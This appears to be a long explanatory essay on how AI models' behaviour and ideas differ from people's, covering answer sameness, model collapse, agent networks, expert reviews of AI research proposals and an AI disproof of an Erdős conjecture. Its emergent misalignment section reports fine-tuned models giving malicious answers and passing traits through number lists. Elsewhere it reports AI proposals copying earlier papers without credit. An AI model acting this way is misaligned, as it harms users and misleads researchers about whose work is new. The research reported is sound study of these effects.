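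A model's representations before and after post-training can have a high similarity score even if something important has changed. Suppose a representation varies along a single dimension, and post-training adds a second, independent one with 1% as much variance. The CKA between the two versions would be above 0.9999, even if whether the model answered or refused a request now depended entirely on the new dimension. Probes for a particular distinction, or experiments that remove a dimension and measure the effect on the answers, are better at detecting such a change.

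## How model behaviour drifts from human behaviour

A similarity score may miss a change that is obvious in a model's behaviour. For example, different models often give much the same answer to an open-ended question, and a little extra training can make a helpful model malicious. A model whose behaviour has changed may have become narrower, repeating a few of the things people do, or noisier, making mistakes that people would not make. Its behaviour is new only if neither of these explains the change.

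### Sameness of answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per model to each request. They compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

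Answers to unrelated requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2, are not a matched baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Any two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Answering the same request therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the measured similarity.

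Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The comparison is very old, though, so people might choose it just as often. The researchers ran a small pilot with paid online participants to find out, but discarded it because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

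Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and a broad set of models. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after controlling for how the answers were structured. Because it has a human baseline, this study is better evidence that models are narrower than people, at least on such tests.

Prompting can recover some of the missing variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as one asking the model to write as a poet known for startling images. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas remained similar and leaned strongly towards digital technology.

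### Rewriting Wikipedia and the news

In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) compared text written by models with the kind of text the models learned from. They gave several models the first 256 words of Wikipedia articles or the first 180 words of news articles and had them write the rest. For the online forum Explain Like I'm Five, they gave the models only the question. The researchers then measured the reading level of each text and four features of its grammar, such as how deeply phrases are nested inside other phrases.

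The main models, from the Llama family, had a narrower spread than the human text in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was the depth of nesting in the forum answers. The models also wrote fewer of the unusually complex sentences that form a long tail in human writing, such as those with a whole clause as their subject ("That the ferry was late surprised nobody").

The averages changed too, moving further apart. Wikipedia and news articles, which were already fairly complex, mostly became more complex, while the simple forum answers stayed about the same or became simpler. The models had learned the differences between the three kinds of writing and exaggerated them.

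The models also carried habits from other kinds of human writing, such as essays and press releases, into articles where they didn't belong. A regenerated Wikipedia article on the letter A ended by praising the letter as important and versatile, and news articles gained quotations from famous people and closing lines that read like advertising.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because each human collection had thousands of authors and each regenerated one came from a single model. The lengths also differed a lot, with Llama's forum answers averaging 311 words and the originals 1,047. All the main models had been through post-training, so it is unclear from the study whether the narrowing began there or in pre-training.

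### Model collapse

Narrowing could build up if later models learn from the output of earlier ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Each generation of models trains on text or images generated by the one before and loses information about the original data, starting with the rarest cases.

Chance alone can make models drift from human behaviour. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a human text. The first model learns from 500 words sampled from that text, and each later model learns from 500 words sampled from the previous model's output. The first sample has a 61% chance of missing the word. If it does, a model that matches its sample exactly will never produce the word, so no later model can learn it.

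The same happens to the spread of a normal distribution. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 numbers from that, and so on. If we estimate the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, the estimate is on average 1% too low, because a sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one. After 100 rounds, the variance is on average 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

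Statisticians can remove this bias by dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100. The variance then stays at 1 on average over many repetitions of the whole experiment, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that in any single repetition it still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because the random changes multiply, so a fall of 50% followed by a rise of 50% leaves 75%. After 100 rounds, a typical repetition has about 36% of its variance left, and a few in which the variance has grown keep the average at 1. With the biased estimate, a typical repetition has only about 13% left. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which treats the process as a random walk of the model's parameters, also finds that biased estimates speed up the collapse.

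Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The model then generated a replacement for the whole dataset, the next model was trained on that replacement, and the process repeated. Later generations still learned part of the task, but they predicted real text less well. They produced more text that was likely under the first model, along with some that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about English parish churches, the first model trained on generated text mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and by the fifth generation the continuation was about something translated into more than 100 languages.

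The models had thus become narrower and noisier. Beam search, which the researchers used to generate text, probably contributed to the narrowing. It looks for highly probable continuations, so it leaves out rare wording even before the next model is trained.

These results depend on discarding the real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models of various sizes and designs avoided collapse when each generation's output was added to the real data and all earlier output. It also proves that, in a simplified setting, the error under this approach stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are.

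The normal distribution shows why keeping the data helps. Suppose the variance stays at 1 and only the mean can drift. If each round's 100 numbers replace the previous ones, every round adds 1/100 to the variance of the mean's error. After 100 rounds, the mean is typically off by about 1, which equals the original standard deviation. If the numbers accumulate, those added in round *i* make up 1/*i* of the total, so they add 1/(100*i*²) to the variance of the error. The sum of 1/*i*² never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the typical error never exceeds √0.0164, or about 0.13.

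Researchers still disagree about how far this protection extends. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which collapse persists when real and generated data are mixed, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), even a small proportion of generated data can induce collapse. The two sides may partly mean different things by "collapse", since an error can stay below a limit and still be larger than it would have been with real data alone. Keeping old human text also doesn't provide the new human text a model needs to follow changes in how people write.

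### Models in conversation

Models can influence each other through conversation, without retraining. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, described conversations between two copies of the model that had no set task. The conversations repeatedly turned to consciousness, gratitude and spiritual themes. Two copies of a model share the same leanings, so each reply may strengthen a slight preference that a human partner would have interrupted. People have written a great deal about these themes, but it is unusual for conversations to reach them so regularly.

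Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers a much larger sample. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of over 150,000 Moltbook agents, which found some communities about human interests such as travel and finance, and others about consciousness, AI alignment and the agents' own identity. The second group's topics are specific to AI but may not be new, since human writers have for decades imagined machines discussing their own minds, and a forum for AI agents encourages such discussion.

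*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. Like people, they posted more after receiving many upvotes, and they objected when others broke a community's norms. But the more the agents interacted, the further they drifted from their declared personas, whereas people tend to specialise. Hostile posts led to more conflict in the replies, but the agents rarely escalated a quarrel and usually dropped out, which people also do, but less often. Post-training that rewards politeness could explain this difference.

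*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found much less social influence. In its analysis, agents ignored feedback and did not adapt to the agents they talked to, and no lasting leaders emerged. An agent's choice of topics seemed to depend on its underlying model or initial prompt. This conflicts with the claim in *MoltNet* that agents respond strongly to approval, although an agent could post more often after upvotes without learning anything from the replies.

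A larger problem is that people set up the agents and could steer them. *Form Without Function* mentions a study that found coordinated bot networks and widespread anti-human sentiment in 19,802 posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites a news report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. A striking post from Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of what agents do without human direction, unless researchers have a record of the agent's instructions.

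### Mixed languages and odd wording

When the reward depends only on the result, reinforcement learning can change how a model writes. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model by rewarding it for correct answers and for following a simple format. The model became good at reasoning, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages in one response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, especially English and Chinese.

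Bilingual people also switch languages mid-thought, and each piece of the model's text came from a human language. The reward did not favour staying in one language. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for consistent language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that this made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered the model's performance. Mixing languages may have helped the model a little, or the extra reward may have competed with the reward for correct answers.

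In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 used familiar English words, such as "overshadow" and "disclaim", in its reasoning where their usual meanings made little sense. The words may have acquired a consistent new meaning that helped the model reason, which would be a small departure from human language. They may also be a meaningless habit that training happened to reward because it appeared in successful attempts. Researchers could test this by replacing the words with neutral ones partway through the reasoning and checking whether the model's later steps change.

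### Broad effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on a single bad habit can also change its behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no malicious answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of malicious answers after fine-tuning was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

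The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intention the examples suggest, not on the code alone. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences from a model told to be evil. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and training on them also led to some malicious answers, especially when the questions were formatted like the training examples.

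One explanation, in line with the view of chatbots as role-players, is that the training makes a malicious character more likely. Suppose a model initially assigns a 0.1% probability to the assistant being malicious, and that a malicious assistant would slip in a security flaw 80% of the time, while a helpful one would do so by accident 5% of the time. Each flawed example multiplies the odds of malice by 16, so three examples raise them from 1:999 to about 4:1. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would provide it and the odds would not change. Fine-tuning favours any change that makes the examples more probable, though it does not literally calculate these odds.

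In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pre-training text, then checked which features became more active after they fine-tuned the model on bad code or bad advice.

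The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other features responded to sarcasm. When the researchers strengthened the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o, its answers sounded like those of a comically evil character. When they weakened it in the misaligned models, malicious answers became rarer. Training one misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its malicious answers to 0.1%. Such a quick recovery is easier to explain if the model had switched between existing characters than if it had slowly built a new one.

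Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B produced malicious answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The researchers also searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most. Many were about fictional villains or people dominating others, and some shared only a mocking tone. Because the models' real training data is not public, the search could identify the kind of text the features respond to but not the texts that created them.

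Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not reliably make the models malicious. With lightly edited human text, the highest rate of malicious answers was 4.6%, and a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same documents as inspiration gave a rate as high as 10.4%, with much less incoherence. Questions and answers inspired by random documents gave 4.0% under the same settings. Both the subject matter and the form of the training text therefore contribute. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the new examples teach the model to play a character from pre-training when it acts as the assistant, whereas a web page about a villain does not.

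Two other results support this explanation. Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a base model, so it does not depend on post-training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the relevant pattern of activity before any harmful fine-tuning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether fine-tuning also weakens a model's ability to keep characters distinct, and proposes testing whether the assistant can turn harmful while that ability stays intact. If the ability weakens, part of the change in behaviour would be noise.

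### Surprise and the human repertoire

When an assistant trained to be helpful suddenly praises tyranny, its answer is surprising but still resembles things people have written. Its pre-training text includes the speeches of tyrants, the dialogue of film villains and many stories about machines that turn on their makers. To show that a model has drifted from human behaviour, researchers would have to compare it with the whole range of human writing, including fiction, and not just with a polite chatbot or an average person.

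To check whether a fine-tuned model's behaviour is new, researchers could ask its base model to continue a story about a malicious AI and see how often it gives the same answers. If it often does, fine-tuning has mainly changed which character the model plays by default. The behaviour is more likely to be new if the base model never produces it in thousands of attempts with many different stories.

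A model may acquire a human-like behaviour in a way that a person would not. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers made GPT-4.1 malicious by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it malicious. The malice was of a familiar kind, but nobody would expect a person to acquire it by studying lists of ordinary numbers.

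## Research ideas and discoveries judged by experts

Text overlap and similarity scores can show that an idea is unusual but not that it is important, so some researchers have asked specialists to judge what models produce. In a few controlled studies, specialists rated research proposals in their own field. Mathematicians have also examined finished proofs, including one that settled a question people had worked on since 1946.

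### Blind ratings of research proposals

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research proposals by experts with proposals by a language model. Forty-nine experts in natural language processing each had ten days to propose a new way of prompting language models, and a program built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and one of the study's researchers checked that the human proposals had kept their content. Seventy-nine experts scored the proposals without knowing where they came from, and wrote 298 reviews.

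On a scale of 1 to 10, the average novelty score was 4.84 for the human proposals and 5.64 for the program's. A third set, which one of the researchers picked by hand from the program's output, scored 5.81. The differences were statistically significant whether the analysis treated each review, each proposal or each reviewer as one data point, but they were not large compared with the spread of the scores. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a random review of a program proposal would give a higher novelty score than a random review of a human one about 62% of the time. The program's proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 versus 6.61), which could be due to chance.

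The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two groups and checked whether the groups agreed on which proposals belonged in the top or bottom quarter. The groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same test, agreement was 72% for papers about language models submitted to a major machine learning conference, where reviewers could also see experimental results.

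Of the 49 experts who wrote ideas, 37 thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, which is close to the middle. The program generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked those by having the model repeatedly pick the better of two. The study therefore compared one ordinary idea from each expert with the program's top few out of about 200 per topic.

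### The same ideas after months of work

A proposal can sound original and still produce poor results. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first study, 19 by people and 24 by the program. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing whose ideas they were. The table shows the ideas' average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers carried them out.

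| Score | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance. This result removes the evidence that the AI ideas were better, but does not show that they were worse.

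The scores probably fell because the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and some wrote that their score assumed it would, while the second group could see the results. One reviewer marked down an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it was hardly better than simply prompting the model to be empathetic. High scores also often fall on a second measurement because luck contributed to the first, but that is unlikely to explain the result here, because the researchers assigned ideas at random and did not select those with high scores.

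Six of the AI proposals also called for evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages. The researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out these six projects did not change the conclusions.

### Looking for copied sources

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked experts to assume that a proposal copied earlier work and to look for the source. Thirteen experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the program from the first study, 4 examples that the program's developers had published, and 10 papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. Experts gave a score of 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 if much of it came from two or three.

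The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the suspected sources' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. They could not reach the authors for most of the other six. Only two documents received the score for complete originality.

One confirmed case was among the four examples published with the first study. The proposal described a way to measure how uncertain a language model is, and its method matched that of a 2023 paper step by step under new names. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". The program's own check for copying, which searches a database of papers and uses a model to compare the closest matches, missed this. The check rejects only about 1% of proposals.

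In a separate test, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% of the copies when it had the original paper, but only 51% when it had to search for the original. Finding the source is the hard part for human reviewers too. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies it checked.

The instruction to look for copying probably produced some false accusations. In four cases, the people who wrote the supposed source lowered the expert's score by two points or more. The experts did not check any human proposals, so the study cannot show that the program copies more than people do.

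### Why the three results fit together

A novelty score depends on what the reviewer has read and how hard they look for earlier versions of an idea. In the first study, reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that a method was not new. But an old method described in new terms can easily pass such a check, and it may even seem more original than a plainly worded idea. A program can therefore get a higher average novelty score than people even if about a quarter of its proposals borrow heavily.

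The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by about a point after the ideas were carried out, perhaps because carrying out an idea makes it easier to see what the method amounts to. Poor results could also have made reviewers less generous about novelty. Afterwards, the AI and human ideas had almost the same novelty scores, so the studies do not show that the AI ideas were less original than an ordinary idea from an expert.

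*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) treats the quality of single ideas as separate from whether a model's ideas as a group resemble those that people pursue. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, the titles of AI proposals had about 76% of the spread of the titles of human papers on the same topics. A simple classifier that saw only the words in a title could tell the two groups apart 94% of the time. The program's proposals thus differed from human work as a group, even where individual proposals copied it. The program used a model from 2024, and newer models may do better.

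### The unit distance problem

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because experts can establish whether a proof is correct. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how to place *n* dots on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, which form eight such pairs in a straight line and 12 in a three-by-three grid.

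In 1946 Erdős found that a large grid can have more pairs of dots at distance 1 if its spacing is less than one unit. Two dots that are *a* steps apart horizontally and *b* steps apart vertically are √(*a*² + *b*²) steps apart. A dot away from the edge has others 5 steps away in 12 directions, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, each such dot has 12 partners at distance 1 instead of four. With a spacing of 1/√1105, each has 32, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways.

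The number 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes is one more than a multiple of 4. Including another such prime doubles the number of directions but also requires a much larger grid. The best choice gives about

*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *c* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, no large set of dots would have that many pairs. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is proportional to *n*^(4/3), which left a wide gap.

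### What the model built

The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number, for arbitrarily large *n*. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians give a shorter version of the proof and their individual opinions of it.

Erdős's grid can be described with complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1 and *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced these with larger number systems. A simpler example is the system of numbers *a* + *b*√2, where each number has a twin, *a* − *b*√2. These numbers are packed infinitely densely on a line, but using each number and its twin as the coordinates of a point in the plane gives a regular grid. In the model's systems, each number has *f* complex versions, and using these as coordinates gives a grid in a space with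 *f* complex dimensions.

The construction takes all the grid points whose *f* versions all have at most a certain size, then flattens the grid onto the plane by keeping only one version of each point as a dot. The pairs of dots one unit apart come from numbers whose versions all have size exactly 1. Adding such a number to a point usually gives another dot one unit away in the plane. The point also moves only one unit in each of the hidden dimensions, so it usually stays within the size limit unless it was close to the edge.

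In a space with many dimensions, most points are close to the edge, so the construction needs a very large number of these special numbers. Some invented figures show why the method works. Suppose that, after the losses at the edge, there are *n* = 1000^*f* dots, each with 2^*f* partners on average. Since log 2/log 1000 is about 0.1, each dot has about *n*^0.1 partners, which gives roughly *n*^1.1 pairs. The number of dots and the number of partners per dot both grow exponentially with *f*, so the extra exponent stays the same as the arrangement gets larger, whereas in Erdős's construction it shrinks.

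The special numbers come from primes that split. Among the complex whole numbers, 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has size 1. In the model's systems, each suitable prime splits into *f* such pairs. With *t* primes, there are 2^(*tf*) ways to choose one factor from each pair. These choices fall into classes, and those in the same class yield special numbers. The largest class contains at least the average number of choices, so there are many special numbers if the choices greatly outnumber the classes. This requires number systems with ever larger *f* in which the same primes split and the number of classes does not grow too fast. Mathematicians already knew how to construct such systems.

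### Where the ideas came from

Alon and colleagues write that the proof relies crucially on ideas that may, "at least in retrospect", be attributed to earlier mathematicians. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had constructed the kind of infinite towers of number systems the proof needs. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown that infinitely many primes can split throughout such a tower. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes for another purpose, though their argument had to produce only one number and the model's proof required many. Others had used such towers to pack spheres and design error-correcting codes. The proof's new step was to apply number systems of growing size to a problem about dots in a plane.

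Arul Shankar, one of the nine, describes this step as a reversal of Erdős's approach. Erdős kept the number system fixed and used more and more primes, while the model kept the primes fixed and let the number system grow. Shankar calls the proof very human but extremely ingenious, and concludes that current models can have original ideas and carry them out.

Will Sawin explains why people could easily have missed the reversal. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number system and take ever larger grids within it. Sawin calculated that this gives essentially the same number of pairs as Erdős's grid, whichever system one chooses. Someone who tried it would have concluded that the choice of system makes no difference, and would have had no reason to try a sequence of systems.

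Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, was less surprised once he learned that the result was a counterexample and saw how it worked. He calls it a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of the original grid. In his view, a person would have had to do four unlikely things to find it, all of which the model did: spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with other number systems, and know the relevant theory.

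Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because someone without the hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which takes one bit. Another would be to generalise the standard construction, and a third, suggested by Sawin, would be to try number systems of increasing size with primes of limited size. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 solution of a related Erdős problem, which introduced surprising new tools. He calls this speculation and says he lacks the background in number theory to assess the proof in detail, but he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*,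 a leading journal, without hesitation.

All four mathematicians agree that most of the ingredients were old and that nobody had combined them in this way. They differ mainly in how much credit the combination deserves. In Boden's terms, the proof is combinational or exploratory, since it changes no rule of mathematics. It also needed no new axioms, so it does not test Zahavy's argument about general relativity.

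The best evidence that the step was not obvious comes from Jacob Tsimerman, who had looked for a counterexample before the model found one. He considered sequences of number systems of limited size. He also thought of using growing ones, but found them frightening to work with because such constructions take a lot of time and often fail. He warns that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

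Melanie Matchett Wood, on the other hand, believes that the experts who examined the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. Nobody can test this now, and it assumes that somebody had told them to look for a counterexample, which is the first of Gowers's hints. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

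The remaining three mathematicians also rate the result highly. Noga Alon says that excellent researchers had tried and failed to solve the problem, and that probably everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Daniel Litt calls it the first result by an AI working alone that he finds exciting in itself, but suspects that specialists had fixed on a wrong belief or lacked the necessary number theory. Victor Wang asks what AI companies owe the mathematicians whose papers their models use, since this model's reasoning suggests that it drew on work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had "executed like an amazing mathematician" but had not invented anything fundamentally new.

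Outsiders have seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning. Shankar reports that in most of it the model tries to construct a counterexample, and that it moves quickly through many ideas before settling on the right one. Claims about how the model found the idea depend on this edited version, but the correctness of the proof does not, since the nine published a complete proof of their own.

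### What people did with the method

Mathematicians quickly improved the result. In the version by Alon and colleagues, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the formula guarantees twice as many pairs as dots only when *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, raised δ to about 0.014 by sharpening every step. With that δ, *n* needs only about 22 digits, if one ignores a constant factor.

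Others applied the idea to different problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques on the sum-product conjecture, which says that no large set of numbers can have both few different sums and few different products. For example, multiplying any two of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 (or one by itself) gives only seven different products, but adding them the same way gives ten different sums. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than the conjecture allows, but the version for whole numbers is still open. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week of the announcement, researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.

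Lee, Pohoata and Zhu (2026), in *The Minkowski Grid Has Robustly Many Repeated Distances*, constructed sets of *n* points in which every subset of more than *n*^(1 − δ) points, for some fixed δ, contains an isosceles triangle. This confirms another conjecture by Erdős, from 1980. Even much smaller subsets of these sets must contain a repeated distance. The proof also gives another counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, without needing the argument about classes. Lee used ChatGPT to discover one of the results.

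These later papers are evidence that the unit distance proof contained a useful idea, just as professional Go players' improvement after studying strong programs was evidence that the programs had found something useful. The idea helped with several problems, whereas an isolated trick would have solved only one. But Sawin found serious obstacles to extending it to the unit distance problem in three dimensions or to the problem that Guth and Katz had studied. Bloom adds that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required new geometric tools, while the counterexample introduced none.

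### Problems that were already solved

A correct proof may not be a new result. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto announced on Bloom's website that he and Liam Price had used a language model to solve Erdős Problem 333. He believed this was the first time a model had solved, entirely on its own, an Erdős problem that no person had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked other users to search the literature more carefully.

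Such cases are common because "open" on the website means only that nobody has told Bloom of a solution. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 conjectures labelled open. Its system solved four of them and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Finding a forgotten solution is useful, but it is search rather than discovery.

Formally checking a proof does not show whether it is new. When Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728 in January 2026, they had another AI tool, Aristotle, check the proof's logic. The check was good evidence that the proof was correct. The evidence that it was new was weaker, because it was based on nobody finding an earlier proof and so depended on how well people had searched.

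Even when a model finds a new proof, it may use other people's ideas without crediting them. Wood points out that the model's paper on unit distances left out closely related work. If a person had left it out, mathematicians would assume that the person did not know the work and had found the ideas independently. A model has probably read most of the literature, so the omission is much weaker evidence of independent discovery.

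### What experts can and cannot establish

Experts can check whether a proof is correct, judge whether the result matters, and identify the closest earlier work they know, but they usually cannot tell whether an idea was in the model's training data. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, researchers whose papers had been copied could recognise their own methods, but the reviewers in the first study apparently did not recognise them. Vintage models largely avoid this problem but are much weaker.

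Selection also distorts expert judgments, because most experts see only a model's successes. In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team reported that its best system had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%. A reader who saw only the nine proofs would not know about the 344 failures. Wood similarly notes that the unit distance proof doesn't show how often models have claimed proofs that were wrong.

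False claims can easily outnumber real solutions when most attempts fail. If a system solved 9 of 353 problems and wrote convincing but wrong proofs for 5% of the rest, it would produce about 17 wrong proofs, and nearly two thirds of its convincing proofs would be wrong. Wood expects that it will often be easier for a model to persuade people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

Selection also affects the comparison with humans. Litt notes that models have produced their best independent mathematics by working through whole lists of problems, while a person chooses a few questions and studies them for years. A model's successes may therefore come disproportionately from problems that happen to suit it, such as those where specialists had overlooked a counterexample. The solutions would be no less new, but they would be a poor guide to how the model would do on a problem someone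 else chose.

Careful judgement also takes time that experts may not have. The unit distance proof was fairly easy to check because the shortened argument takes only a few pages. Wang suspects people would have been less willing to check a longer one. Bloom says users with little training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that a model wrote and checked and no person will ever read. Comparisons with people may also become harder. Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped working on them because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. If others do the same, nobody will know which of the remaining problems people could have solved.

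A fairer test would fix the list of problems in advance, report every attempt, and have experts search the literature for each solution before anyone announces it. The DeepMind team's figure of 9 in 353 comes closer to this than a single famous proof because it includes the failures. But the team considered only problems that someone had already written in formal logic, so the rate may not apply to the rest of Bloom's list, let alone the rest of mathematics.
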